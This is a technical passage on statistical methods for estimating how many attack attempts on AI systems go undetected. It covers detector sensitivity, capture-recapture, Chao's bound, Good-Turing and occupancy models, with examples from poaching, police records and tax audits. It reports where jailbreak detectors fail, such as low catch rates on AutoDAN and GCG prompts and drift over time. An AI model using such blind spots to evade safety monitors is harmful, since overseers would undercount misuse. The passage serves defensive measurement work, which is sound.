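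A sample with too many flagged items further inflates the sensitivity estimate unless the analyst weights the items to correct for it. Liu and colleagues deliberately included extra flagged skills in their sample of 200. They reweighted the results by whether each skill was truly vulnerable, but this cannot correct sensitivity because every vulnerable skill gets the same weight. Weighting by whether the scanner had flagged each skill would lower the sensitivity estimate from 82.5% to about 80% and raise the estimated prevalence to about 28%.

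A safety team can avoid the shortage of positives by inserting seeded attempts. If it inserts 1,000 and sensitivity is 30%, the sampling error will be only about 3 percentage points. The team must exclude the seeds from its count of real attempts. Seeds that pass through the whole system can also reveal within a day that a gate is disconnected.

However, the measured sensitivity applies only to the types of attack that the team thought to include. It will usually be too high, because the people who write the tests tend to imagine the same attacks as the people who built the detector, and the estimate of attempts will then be too low. But if the team seeds only sophisticated attacks while most real attackers paste old prompts from a forum, it will underestimate sensitivity and overestimate attempts.

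The choice of seeds can change the estimate tenfold. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in their benchmark at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also tested it on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated techniques for finding text that makes a model comply. The detector had seen neither in training, and it caught only 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. A team with 2,000 real flags in its log would estimate about 2,000 attempts if it had seeded the benchmark's jailbreaks, and about 20,000 if it had seeded the automated ones.

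The number of seeds can also overstate the evidence. Piet and colleagues made their 1,600 AutoDAN prompts by combining 32 attack strings with 50 harmful requests. A detector that misses one string will probably miss it with most of the requests, so the test is closer to 32 independent trials than to 1,600.

A defender can correct the count for each known type of attempt separately, by dividing the number of real flags for that type by the detector's sensitivity to it, and then add up the results. This removes the need to guess how common each type is. It doesn't work for a type the detector never flags, or for one that nobody thought to test.

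Past confirmed cases are real attacks, so they don't depend on the testers' imagination, but they share the selection bias of all detected attempts. Using cases that a different detector found reduces the bias without removing it. In the earlier example, 100 careless attempts had a 60% chance of detection and 100 careful ones had a 5% chance, so the confirmed cases would be 60 careless attempts and 5 careful ones. A new detector with the same strengths would catch about 36 of these 65, so its sensitivity would appear to be 56%, when its sensitivity to all attempts is 32.5%. A defender who divided 65 detections by 56% would estimate about 117 attempts instead of 200.

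Cases from incident investigations can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the detector blocks the attacks it recognises, those attacks never become incidents, and the investigated cases are mainly the ones it missed.

All three methods also need a definition of a positive that matches what the defender is counting. Piet and colleagues built a second detector that replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with ten others and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The defender here is counting all attempts, successful or not, so 81.5% is the right figure. Using 95.9% would make the estimated number of attempts about 15% too low.

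### How sensitivity changes over time

A correct measurement of sensitivity can go out of date as attacks change. Piet and colleagues tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 innocent requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

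This drift would have had little effect on an estimate of the number of attempts. Sensitivity fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, so a defender who kept using the old figure would have underestimated attempts by about 5%. But the share of attempts that escaped detection rose more than 27-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%, so the defender's estimate of the number of missed attempts would have been far too low.

Piet and colleagues found that retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept its sensitivity at 99.7%, as good as retraining on human labels. This worked because the attacks changed slowly. When they trained the first version on only one week of data, retraining on its own labels no longer worked as well as retraining on human labels. The detector's own labels also can't be used to check its sensitivity, because any attack it misses enters the training data labelled as an innocent request.

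These low miss rates, 0.2% and 5.5%, apply to a narrow group of attacks. The benchmark covers human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. About 3,000 of the 3,900 examples came from 76 templates on a public website, and the researchers used each template's votes to simulate how often people used it. The rest came from other public sources, so somebody had already published or collected every attack. The miss rates don't carry over to unknown attacks, to attacks spread over several messages, or to attackers who adapt to the detector.

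### Prediction-powered inference

Companies now often use language models to grade other models' output, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". This has renewed interest in methods for correcting imperfect labels. These methods also apply when a language model judges whether a conversation is an attempt.

The main alternative to Rogan–Gladen is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs a random audit of the same traffic and corrects the flag rate by the average error in that audit:

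estimated prevalence = flag rate in log − (flag rate in audit − attempt rate in audit)

Suppose that in an audit of 22,000 conversations, the detector flags 26 and reviewers find 15 attempts. The flag rate in the audit is then 0.05 percentage points above the attempt rate. The defender can subtract this difference from the log's flag rate of 0.12% to get a prevalence of 0.07%, or 7,000 attempts, without calculating sensitivity or the false positive rate.

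A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the detector:

estimated prevalence = attempt rate in audit + *λ* × (flag rate in log − flag rate in audit)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the audit. The best value depends on how closely the flags follow the true labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the labelled items are a random sample of the same data and the judge is imperfect. PPI++ with the best *λ* has an even lower variance, and no standard estimator can beat it without further information. On comparisons between chatbots, with human labels for 10% of the data, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Since a proportion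 must lie between 0 and 1, an interval 0.96 wide excludes almost no possible values.

Their simulations cover prevalences from 10% to 90%, far above those in most attack logs. The running example has 6,700 attempts in 10 million conversations and a random audit of 22,000 conversations. Their variance formulas give the following standard errors for this example.

| Method | Standard error, in attempts |
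|---|---|
| Random audit alone | 1,740 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7,610 |
| PPI | 2,580 |
| PPI++ | 1,700 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the audit only to estimate error rates and relies on the small difference between two noisy flag rates. PPI also does worse than the audit alone, because most flags are false alarms and add noise. PPI++ avoids this by choosing a *λ* of about 0.17, but improves only slightly on the audit alone. With a detector this weak, the defender would gain more by using risk scores to decide which conversations to audit.

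Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared a Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same labels for a direct human estimate. Their formula implies that even for a judge with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the correction works better only if the true share of positives is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the formula's condition for the correction to work better, though one did on an easier benchmark.

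### When the labels come from somewhere else

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the share of attempts in the labelled data differs from the share in the log. Suppose a defender tests the detector on 500 seeded attempts and 500 innocent conversations, and it flags about 150 of the 1,000. The flag rate is then 35 percentage points below the attempt rate. PPI would add that difference to the log's flag rate and conclude that 3.5 million of the 10 million conversations were attempts. Rogan–Gladen uses the test set only to measure the two error rates, which don't depend on the mix of attempts and innocent conversations. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as they varied the share of positives in the labelled data, while PPI did not.

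This robustness requires the detector to have the same chance of flagging an attempt in the test set as in the log, and the same chance of flagging an innocent conversation. Fiedler shows how badly the correction can fail when these chances differ. A language model grading biology answers had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, applying shared error rates to both models gave a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

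Defenders face the same risk when they compare months, languages or groups of customers. For example, a news story about a poisoning might prompt many innocent questions about toxins and raise the false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%. The log would then contain about 1,000 extra flags, and a defender who kept using the old rate would overestimate the number of attempts by about 3,300. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each group before sharing error rates between them, although this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

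## Estimating unseen attackers from overlapping and repeated detections

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs a measured sensitivity. Capture–recapture methods, which ecologists use to count animals, instead estimate the detection probability from the overlap between searches or from repeated detections of the same individual.

### Two detectors

Suppose detector A finds 90 attempts in a log, detector B finds 60, and 18 attempts are on both lists. B's 60 attempts can serve as a test set for A. A found 18 of them, so its detection probability is about 30%, and its 90 detections imply 300 attempts in total. The general formula is

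*N* = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two detectors together found 132 different attempts, so the other 168 escaped both.

The formula assumes a closed population, meaning here that both detectors search the same attempts. Two classifiers that scan the same stored log meet this condition. The condition fails if one detector is a filter that blocks requests before the other can see them, and the tiny overlap then makes the estimate far too high. The defender must also match the two lists correctly. If 3 of the 18 shared attempts go unmatched because the two systems use different identifiers, the estimate rises from 300 to 360. False alarms can also inflate the estimate, so reviewers should remove them before calculating it.

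The other two assumptions are independence and equal detectability. The lists are independent if a detection by A doesn't change B's chance of detecting the same attempt. Equal detectability means that each detector is as likely to catch one attempt as any other, which is unlikely when some attackers hide better than others. Strictly, only one of the two detectors has to meet this condition. A random audit by perfect reviewers would meet it, and using the formula would then be equivalent to measuring the other detector's sensitivity by audit.

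### Careless and careful attackers

Suppose 200 careless attackers and 800 careful ones use a system with two detectors that work independently. Each detector catches a careless attacker with probability 0.8 and a careful one with probability 0.05.

| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Found by A | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Found by B | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Found by both | 128 | 2 | 130 |

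The estimate is 200 × 200 / 130, or about 308 attackers, but the true number is 1,000. Because B's list consists mostly of careless attackers, A appears to catch 65% of attackers when it really catches 20%.

The usual 95% interval for this estimate is about 289 to 326. It is narrow because the overlap is large, but it accounts only for random error. A defender who relied on it would be confident in an estimate less than a third of the true number.

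On average, the formula gives the true total multiplied by

(average chance for A × average chance for B) / average of the two chances multiplied together

In the example this factor is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.13, or 0.31. It falls below 1, making the estimate too low, whenever the attackers who are easy for A to catch are also easy for B. If the detectors have opposite strengths, the estimate is too high. Suppose A catches 80% of 500 role-play attempts and 5% of 500 attempts in an unusual language, while B does the reverse. Each detector finds 425 attempts, and 40 of these are found by both, so the estimate is about 4,500, although the true number is again 1,000. Zeng and colleagues' pattern list and harassment labels look for different things, so an estimate based on them could also be too high.

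### What more detectors can repair

A third detector lets the defender check whether the lists are independent. Three detectors produce eight possible detection patterns, from "found by all" to "found by none", and the log supplies the count for every pattern except the last. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each expected count as the sum of a constant, a term for each detector and a term for each pair of detectors that tend to agree. With all three pairs included, the model has seven terms for seven observed counts. To estimate the missing count, the defender has to assume that the association between any two detectors is the same whether or not the third found the attacker.

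Under this assumption, the number missed by all three is

(found by all three × product of the three counts found by exactly one detector) / product of the three counts found by exactly two

Adding a third detector of the same quality to the careless-and-careful example raises the estimated total from 308 to about 690. This is much closer to the true total of 1,000 but still too low, because mixing two kinds of attacker creates a three-way association that the model leaves out.

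Another approach is to model the two kinds directly. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) proved in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that, when each individual has the same chance of detection in every search, a model with *m* classes of individual is identifiable only if there are at least 2*m* searches. Two classes therefore need four searches. Four equally good detectors would catch about 142 attackers once, 42 twice, 82 three times and 82 four times. The dip at two suggests separate groups, and a two-class model fitted to these counts would recover the total of 1,000.

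### Different totals that fit the same data

The two-class model works here because there really are two classes, which a defender working from a log would not know. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of how detectability varies can predict essentially the same observations but imply very different totals.

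Link gave a clear example in a reply printed with Holzmann and colleagues' article. Scaled to 650 attackers detected over four searches, it has 280 caught once, 180 twice, 120 three times and 70 four times. These counts fit a population in which three-quarters of attackers have a 25% chance of detection in each search and the rest have a 75% chance. They fit equally well if the chances follow a smooth beta distribution, with many close to zero. The two-class model implies about 853 attackers, of whom about 203 were missed, while the beta model implies 1,280, of whom about 630 were missed. More traffic wouldn't help to choose between the models, because both predict exactly the same proportions of detected attackers caught once, twice, three times and four times.

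Ruling out almost undetectable attackers doesn't solve the problem. In *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (2004), Link constructed two populations in which every animal had at least a 5% chance of capture over six searches. Both populations produced identical data, but for every 100 animals caught, 22 were missed in one and 15 in the other. With five searches and two commonly used smooth distributions of capture probability, the predicted data were almost identical, but the number missed was 83 under one distribution and 156 under the other.

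Holzmann and colleagues replied that researchers can identify the total if they assume that detectability follows one family of distributions, such as the beta. Link accepted the mathematics but objected that the data can't show which family is right. Link's objection matters more to a defender than Holzmann's result does, since nobody has good grounds for believing that attackers' detectability follows a beta distribution.

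Link recommended measuring the causes of the variation instead. If the defender could tell careless attackers from careful ones, separate two-list estimates would give 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 careless attackers and 40 × 40 / 2 = 800 careful ones, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. However, the estimate for careful attackers depends on only two of them appearing on both lists. If only one did, the estimate would be 1,600, and if none did, there would be no estimate.

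A defender who doesn't know how detectability varies may still be able to set a minimum for the share of attackers that went undetected. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that one type of estimate of this share, which leaves the distribution of detectability unspecified, converges to the sharpest lower bound that can be estimated.

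### Repeated detections by one detector

A defender with only one detector can count how often it catches each account. The accounts it never catches are missing from the record, so the defender has to estimate their number from how many accounts were caught once, twice and three times.

The simplest model assumes that detections per account follow a Poisson distribution with the same mean *λ* for every attacker. The chance of no detections is then e^(−*λ*). Because accounts with no detections are missing, the observed counts follow a zero-truncated Poisson distribution:

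P(*k* detections, given at least one) = *λ*^*k* e^(−*λ*) / [*k*! (1 − e^(−*λ*))]

The mean of the zero-truncated Poisson distribution is *λ* / (1 − e^(−*λ*)). The defender finds the *λ* that makes this equal to the average number of detections per detected account, then estimates the total number of attacking accounts by dividing the number of detected accounts by 1 − e^(−*λ*), the chance of detecting an account at least once.

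Suppose a detector catches 120 accounts once, 30 twice and 5 three times. That is 195 detections of 155 accounts, or an average of 1.26 per detected account. This average gives a *λ* of about 0.48, so each account has about a 38% chance of being detected at least once. The estimated total is 155 / 0.38, or about 408 accounts, so the detector missed about 253.

This estimate is too low if some attackers are harder to catch than others. Anne Chao, a statistician, derived a lower bound in 1987 that allows for such differences. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review the argument, which has a simple Poisson version. If account *i* has mean *λ*ᵢ, the expected numbers of accounts with zero, one and two detections are

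*f*₀ = sum of e^(−*λ*ᵢ)

*f*₁ = sum of *λ*ᵢ e^(−*λ*ᵢ)

*f*₂ = ½ × sum of *λ*ᵢ² e^(−*λ*ᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, implies that *f*₀ × 2*f*₂ is at least *f*₁². Therefore

*f*₀ ≥ *f*₁² / 2*f*₂

If the detector caught 120 accounts once and 30 twice, there are at least about 120² / (2 × 30) = 240 accounts it never caught. This bound ignores accounts with three or more detections, because attackers who are easy to catch provide little information about those who are hard to catch.

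The 240 is itself an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 144 to 401 by Chao's variance formula, so the true minimum could be well below 240. Chao and Colwell explain that the bound is close to the actual number missed if the undetected cases are about as easy to detect as those seen exactly once. In the careless-and-careful example, the undetected cases are much harder to detect. With four equally good detectors, the version of the bound for a fixed number of searches gives a total of about 530, which is correct as a minimum but little more than half the true total.

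### Offenders in Dutch police records

van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, applied the truncated Poisson model to arrests in the five Dutch police regions reported to keep the best records. For illegal possession of firearms in 1998 and 1999, police had arrested 2,561 people once, 72 twice and 5 three times. For drunk driving in 2000, they had arrested 8,877 people once, 481 twice, 52 three times, 8 four times and one person five times.

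The researchers modelled each person's arrest rate using age, sex, police region, age at first offence and criminal history. They then applied the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weighting each arrested person by the inverse of their estimated chance of at least one arrest. Unlike in a random audit, these probabilities come from a model, so the accuracy of the weights depends on the model's assumptions.

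Van der Heijden and colleagues estimated that there were 62,722 people with illegal firearms (95% interval 43,973 to 81,471) and 113,771 drunk drivers (99,857 to 127,685). Police had arrested about 4% of the first group and 8% of the second. When the model left out personal characteristics, the estimates fell to 44,201 and 78,710. Adding characteristics that affect the arrest rate raises the total because a model with a single average rate underestimates how many low-rate offenders the police missed. For drunk driving, a statistical test showed that the final model still left some variation unexplained, so they treated that estimate as a lower bound.

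A few record-keeping errors could have changed these results considerably. If 10 of the 72 people listed with two firearms arrests had been arrested only once but recorded twice, correcting the records would raise Chao's estimate of the number never arrested from about 45,500 to 53,300. The police had removed duplicates as far as possible before the study. The estimates exclude anyone the police had no chance of arresting, such as a person who keeps a gun buried at home.

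The Poisson model assumes that an arrest doesn't change a person's chance of another one. Van der Heijden and colleagues studied arrest reports and interviewed police officers, and concluded that changes in police behaviour could not have had a large effect, but they had no comparable evidence about offenders. In *Estimation of the population size by using the one-inflated positive Poisson model*, Godwin and Böhning (2017) reanalysed the same counts, assuming that some people learn from their first arrest how to avoid a second. Such people increase the number arrested once but not the number arrested twice, so the Poisson model underestimates how effective the police are and overestimates the hidden population.

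| Method | Illegal firearms | Drunk driving |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested | 2,638 | 9,419 |
| Poisson, allowing for learned avoidance | 15,334 | 30,479 |
| Poisson, same rate for everyone | 44,201 | 78,710 |
| Chao's lower bound | 48,184 | 91,333 |
| Poisson, rate depends on characteristics | 62,722 | 113,771 |

Chao's lower bound is three times the estimate that allows for learned avoidance. The bound can exceed that estimate because its proof also assumes that detection doesn't change attackers' behaviour.

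The plain Poisson model fits the firearms data poorly. Van der Heijden and colleagues attributed this to differences between people, and found no significant misfit after adding criminal histories to the model. Allowing for these differences raised the estimated total. Godwin and Böhning instead attributed the poor fit to people learning to avoid detection, which lowered the estimate. Both explanations may be right. When Godwin and Böhning made both adjustments to Dutch data on illegal immigrants, allowing for personal characteristics nearly doubled the estimates, while allowing for avoidance halved them.

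The model that fits the data better may not be the right one. In Godwin and Böhning's simulations, when learned avoidance had produced the data, a model based only on differences between people usually still fitted better, but its population estimate was badly wrong.

The lower firearms estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data. *The identity of the zero-truncated, one-inflated likelihood and the zero-one-truncated likelihood* (2019) shows that modelling an excess of people arrested exactly once is equivalent to estimating the arrest rate from people with at least two arrests. The firearms data include only 77 such people. If police had arrested only three people three times, rather than five people, the estimate would have been about 24,000 instead of 15,334. The method is more useful with larger datasets. The paper applied it to 227,578 drink-drivers observed in Britain and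 estimated that they were about 10% of all drink-drivers, with an interval of 9% to 12%.

### Why bans destroy repeat counts

An online platform may ban an account as soon as it detects an attempt, which prevents a second detection. Van der Heijden and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem with arrests, where detention prevents a second arrest and so makes the estimated population too large.

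If every detection leads to an immediate ban, no account can be detected twice. A log with 150 banned accounts will show 150 accounts detected once each, whether there were 200 attackers or 200,000. The Poisson model then estimates *λ* as zero and the total as infinite. Chao's formula has a version for data with no accounts detected twice, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, which would give 11,175 undetected accounts, but that figure depends only on the number of bans. A model of learned avoidance can't help either, because it estimates the detection rate from repeat detections.

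Slower bans leave some repeat detections but still distort the estimate. Suppose that without bans, 120 accounts would be detected once and 30 twice, but bans remove 24 of the 30 before their second detection. The log then contains 144 accounts detected once and 6 detected twice, and Chao's formula gives 1,728 undetected accounts instead of 240. Banned attackers may also return with new accounts, which adds more accounts detected once unless the defender can link them to the same person.

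The defender could preserve some repeat counts by delaying bans for a random share of detected accounts, but this would mean knowingly letting some attackers continue. Another option is the removal method, which fisheries researchers use when they take fish out of the water as they count them. If a platform bans 100 accounts in one month and 80 in the next with the same effort, the fall suggests that it catches 20% of the remaining attackers each month and that there were 500 at the start. This method only works if no new attackers arrive, which is rarely true of a service open to the public.

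### Methods that nobody has seen yet

Repeat counts can also help to estimate how many attempts use unfamiliar methods. Suppose reviewers sort 500 detected attempts by method and find 40 methods that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the share of attempts that use methods not yet seen is

methods seen exactly once / attempts examined = 40 / 500 = 8%

This works because an attempt picked at random from the 500 has an 8% chance of being one of the 40 whose method appears in none of the other 499. If attackers keep choosing methods as before, the next attempt should have about the same chance of using a new method. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the approach while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, when they needed to estimate the frequencies of rare code elements, including some that had not yet appeared.

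*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to software testing, to find what fraction of users would encounter a bug that no tester had reported. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3%, while the true chance of encountering an undiscovered bug averaged 27.7%. After 50 reports, the averages were 8.1% and 7.7%.

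The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the same simulation, it was at least as high as the true value in 53% of trials with 25 reports and 57% of trials with 50. A defender who needs a safe upper limit for a single log should add a margin for random error.

That margin can be large in small samples. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a result that the worst-case mean squared error in estimating this "missing mass" is at least about 0.608/*n* for *n* observations. For 500 attempts, the typical error in the worst case is therefore at least about 3.5 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 8%. With ten attempts, the Good–Turing estimate can easily be 100%, if all ten use different methods, or zero, if each method appears at least twice.

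McCabe and Huang propose an alternative for such small samples. Their method starts with a guess at the missing share and the number of unseen types, scales down the observed frequencies to make room for those types, and calculates what share a sample of that size would be expected to miss. The guess is adjusted until the guessed and calculated shares match. They developed the method mainly to estimate entropy, a measure of diversity, and it performed well in simulations with ten observations from 72 distributions. It still needs an estimate of the number of unseen types, which an attack log may not support.

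For a defender, the choice of sample matters more than the choice of formula. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the same calculation has a different meaning when the observations come from a machine generating random inputs rather than users. Similarly, if a company's own testers produce the attacks, the result is the chance that their next attack will be new to them, not an estimate of what real attackers will do.

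Estimates based on detected attempts have a similar limitation. Suppose half of all attempts use methods that the detector never recognises, and the other half use ten well-known prompts that each appear many times in the log. No method in the log occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though half of all attempts use unseen methods. Applying the formula to attempts from a random audit avoids this problem if reviewers can recognise the unfamiliar methods.

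The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a method. If they treat every change of wording as a new method, nearly all methods will occur once, and the unseen share will seem close to 100%. Repeated use of a method by one attacker lowers the estimate. If one attacker's script adds 500 copies of a familiar prompt to the 500 attempts in the example, the estimate falls from 8% to 4%, even though the other attackers haven't changed their behaviour. A low unseen share can still include a serious threat, because the formula gives a dangerous new method no more weight than a harmless one.

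## Separating whether an attack happened from whether it was detected

Capture–recapture starts from attackers whom the defender has caught at least once. Many defenders also know where they looked and found nothing, such as the map squares a patrol crossed or the tax returns an examiner passed. Statistical models can use these negative results if they have one equation for whether an attack happened and another for whether it was detected.

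### Two equations and one observation

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an item with features *x* is an attack, and let *G*(*z*) be the probability that the defender detects an attack under conditions *z*. For a tax return, *x* might include the taxpayer's income and *z* the examiner's experience. If there are no false alarms, and no unrecorded factor affects both attack and detection, each item has two possible outcomes:

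P(detection) = *F*(*x*)·*G*(*z*)

P(no detection) = 1 − *F*(*x*)·*G*(*z*)

The second line covers both items that were not attacks and attacks that the defender missed. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items, and fitting the model means finding the parameters that maximize it. *F* covers only whether an attack happens. When an attacker picks one of several targets, models of choice between routes can replace *F*.

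The data depend only on the product of *F* and *G*, so when a feature might affect both, it is hard to tell how much it affects each. Suppose patrols find snares in 12% of the squares near a road and in 6% of remote squares. Three explanations fit these figures equally well.

| Explanation | Squares with snares, near road | Detection, near road | Squares with snares, remote | Detection, remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
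| Fewer snares in remote squares | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Same number, harder to find | 40% | 30% | 40% | 15% |
| More snares, much harder to find | 40% | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Park managers who believed the first explanation would concentrate patrols near roads, while those who believed the third would send them to remote squares. They could not determine which explanation was right by collecting ten more years of the same records.

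In his tax models, Feinstein avoided this problem by never putting the same variable in both equations. For example, the complexity of a return could affect detection but not evasion. This assumption about taxpayers may be wrong, because a complicated return may also offer more opportunities to cheat.

### Repeated visits and the occupancy model

Ecologists have the same difficulty with animals that are present but hidden, so they visit sites repeatedly. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) gives the standard model. Applied to attacks, it has two unknowns: *ψ*, the share of sites that have been attacked, and *p*, the chance that one visit to an attacked site detects the attack. The model assumes that each site's status stays the same throughout the survey.

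If the second of three visits finds an attack and the other two find nothing, the probability of that history is

*ψ*(1 − *p*) × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If all three visits find nothing, either they all missed an attack or there was none to find:

*ψ*(1 − *p*)³ + (1 − *ψ*)

Suppose attackers have hit 40% of 10,000 sites, and each visit to an attacked site has a 30% chance of finding the attack. The defender sees only the last column of this table.

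| Visits that found an attack | Attacked sites | Other sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,372 | 6,000 | 7,372 |
| 1 | 1,764 | 0 | 1,764 |
| 2 | 756 | 0 | 756 |
| 3 | 108 | 0 | 108 |

The patrols find attacks at only 2,628 sites, or 26%, because three visits together miss 0.7³, or 34%, of the attacked sites. We can estimate how many they missed from the number of visits that found an attack at each site. At an attacked site, the probability that exactly one visit finds the attack is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and the probability that exactly two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so the ratio of two-find sites to one-find sites is *p*/(1 − *p*). Here the ratio is 756/1,764, or 3/7, so *p* is 30%. Three visits therefore find 65.7% of attacked sites, which puts the total number of attacked sites at 2,628/0.657, or 4,000, which is 40% of all sites.

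The sites with three finds provide a check on the model. If the model is right, there should be *p*/[3(1 − *p*)] times as many sites with three finds as with two. This predicted ratio is one-seventh, which matches the observed ratio of 108/756. Two visits would be enough to calculate both rates, but not to check the model as well.

The standard error of the estimated 40% is about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 sites and about 15 points with 40. MacKenzie and colleagues simulated 243 combinations of survey size, occupancy, detection probability (*p*), number of visits and missing data. The estimates were reasonably unbiased when *p* was at least 0.3 with five or more visits, or at least 0.5 with two visits. When detection was poor, the estimated occupancy sometimes rose to nearly 100%, with a misleadingly small standard error. They advise distrusting any estimate close to 100% if *p* is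 below 0.15, especially with fewer than seven visits.

They also applied the model to volunteers' records of calling frogs and toads at 29 wetland sites in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 sites (34%), and the model estimated that the toads occupied 49%, with a standard error of about 13 points. The volunteers heard spring peepers, which are small, loud frogs, at 83% of sites, and the model estimated that they occupied 85%.

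One of several ways the model's assumptions can fail is that some attacks are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of the attacked sites in the example have a detection probability of 55% and the other half 5%, so the average is still 30%. The patrols then find attacks at 21% of sites, and the model estimates that attackers hit 24% of sites when they actually hit 40%. This is the earlier problem of careless and careful attackers. MacKenzie and colleagues dealt with it only where recorded features of a site explain the difference, and left the rest for later work.

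False alarms raise the estimate of how many sites were attacked. Miller (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, noted that ecologists had paid them less attention than misses. If each visit to an unattacked site has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 178 unattacked sites are recorded as attacked, nearly all on only one visit. These single finds lower the model's estimate of how often patrols detect attacks, so its estimate of attacked sites rises from 4,000 to about 4,430, an increase of more than twice the 178 false sites.

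Rangers also remove the snares they find, which changes the site's status. If the defender counts later visits to a cleared site as misses, no site ever has two finds, and the estimated share of attacked sites goes to 100%. The defender can avoid this by leaving those later visits out, which the model allows. There are then 1,200 first finds on the first visit, 840 on the second and 588 on the third. Each number is 70% of the one before, so rangers find 30% of the remaining attacked sites on each visit. This still requires that poachers set no new snares between visits. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* (2003) extends the model to let sites change status between seasons.

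### The expectation–maximisation algorithm

Estimating the two rates would be simple if the defender knew which of the 7,372 sites without finds had been attacked. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm instead assigns each of these sites a probability of having been attacked, re-estimates the rates by treating the probabilities as counts, and repeats both steps.

The expectation step calculates the chance that a site with no finds was attacked, given the current guesses for *ψ* and *p*:

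*w* = *ψ*(1 − *p*)³ / [*ψ*(1 − *p*)³ + 1 − *ψ*]

The maximisation step adds the expected number of missed sites to the known ones and recalculates both rates. The patrols made 3,600 finds in total (1,764 + 2 × 756 + 3 × 108), so

attacked sites = 2,628 + 7,372*w*

*ψ* = attacked sites / 10,000

*p* = 3,600 / (3 × attacked sites)

Starting from a guess of 50% for both rates, the algorithm produces these values.

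| Round | Chance that a site with no finds was attacked | Attacked sites | *ψ* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 3,447 | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 3,566 | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 3,920 | 39.2% | 30.6% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 3,989 | 39.9% | 30.1% |
| Limit | 18.6% | 4,000 | 40.0% | 30.0% |

No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but progress is often slow. In this example a computer could maximise the likelihood directly. EM is more useful in larger models, where the maximisation step can be an ordinary regression that counts each undetected item partly as an attack and partly as a non-attack.

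EM cannot separate *ψ* from *p* when the data lack the information to do so. Suppose patrols visit each of the 10,000 sites only once and find 1,200 attacks. Starting from guesses of 20% for *ψ* and 50% for *p*, EM settles after one round on 21.8% and 55.1%. Starting from 90% and 10%, it settles on 90.3% and 13.3%. Both pairs multiply to 12% and have exactly the same likelihood, so the software will report that EM has converged in either case. Running EM from several very different starting points is a quick way to detect this problem.

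### Detection-controlled estimation

Tax authorities seldom examine the same return three times. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) uses differences between inspectors instead. Feinstein had previously written about safety violations at American nuclear power plants, where the regulator also knows only what its inspectors find.

Suppose tax returns are randomly assigned to two examiners. One finds evasion on 30% of their returns and the other on 15%, so the first must catch twice the share of evaders. If the better examiner catches every evader, 30% of taxpayers evade. If that examiner catches 60% of evaders, 50% of taxpayers evade, and if the examiner catches only 30%, all taxpayers evade. The comparison gives the ratio of the two detection rates and a minimum evasion rate, but any evasion rate from 30% to 100% would fit the data.

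In the early versions of the model, an examiner found either all of the evasion on a return or none of it. Feinstein's 1991 version, which he applied to IRS audits of returns for 1982 and 1985, also allowed for partial detection. If an examiner finds $1,000 of hidden income, the taxpayer may have hidden exactly $1,000, or $2,000 of which the examiner found half, or some other larger amount. The likelihood adds up these possibilities, weighting each by how likely such a taxpayer is to hide that amount and how likely such an examiner is to find that fraction of it. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns, enough to estimate a separate detection rate for each of them.

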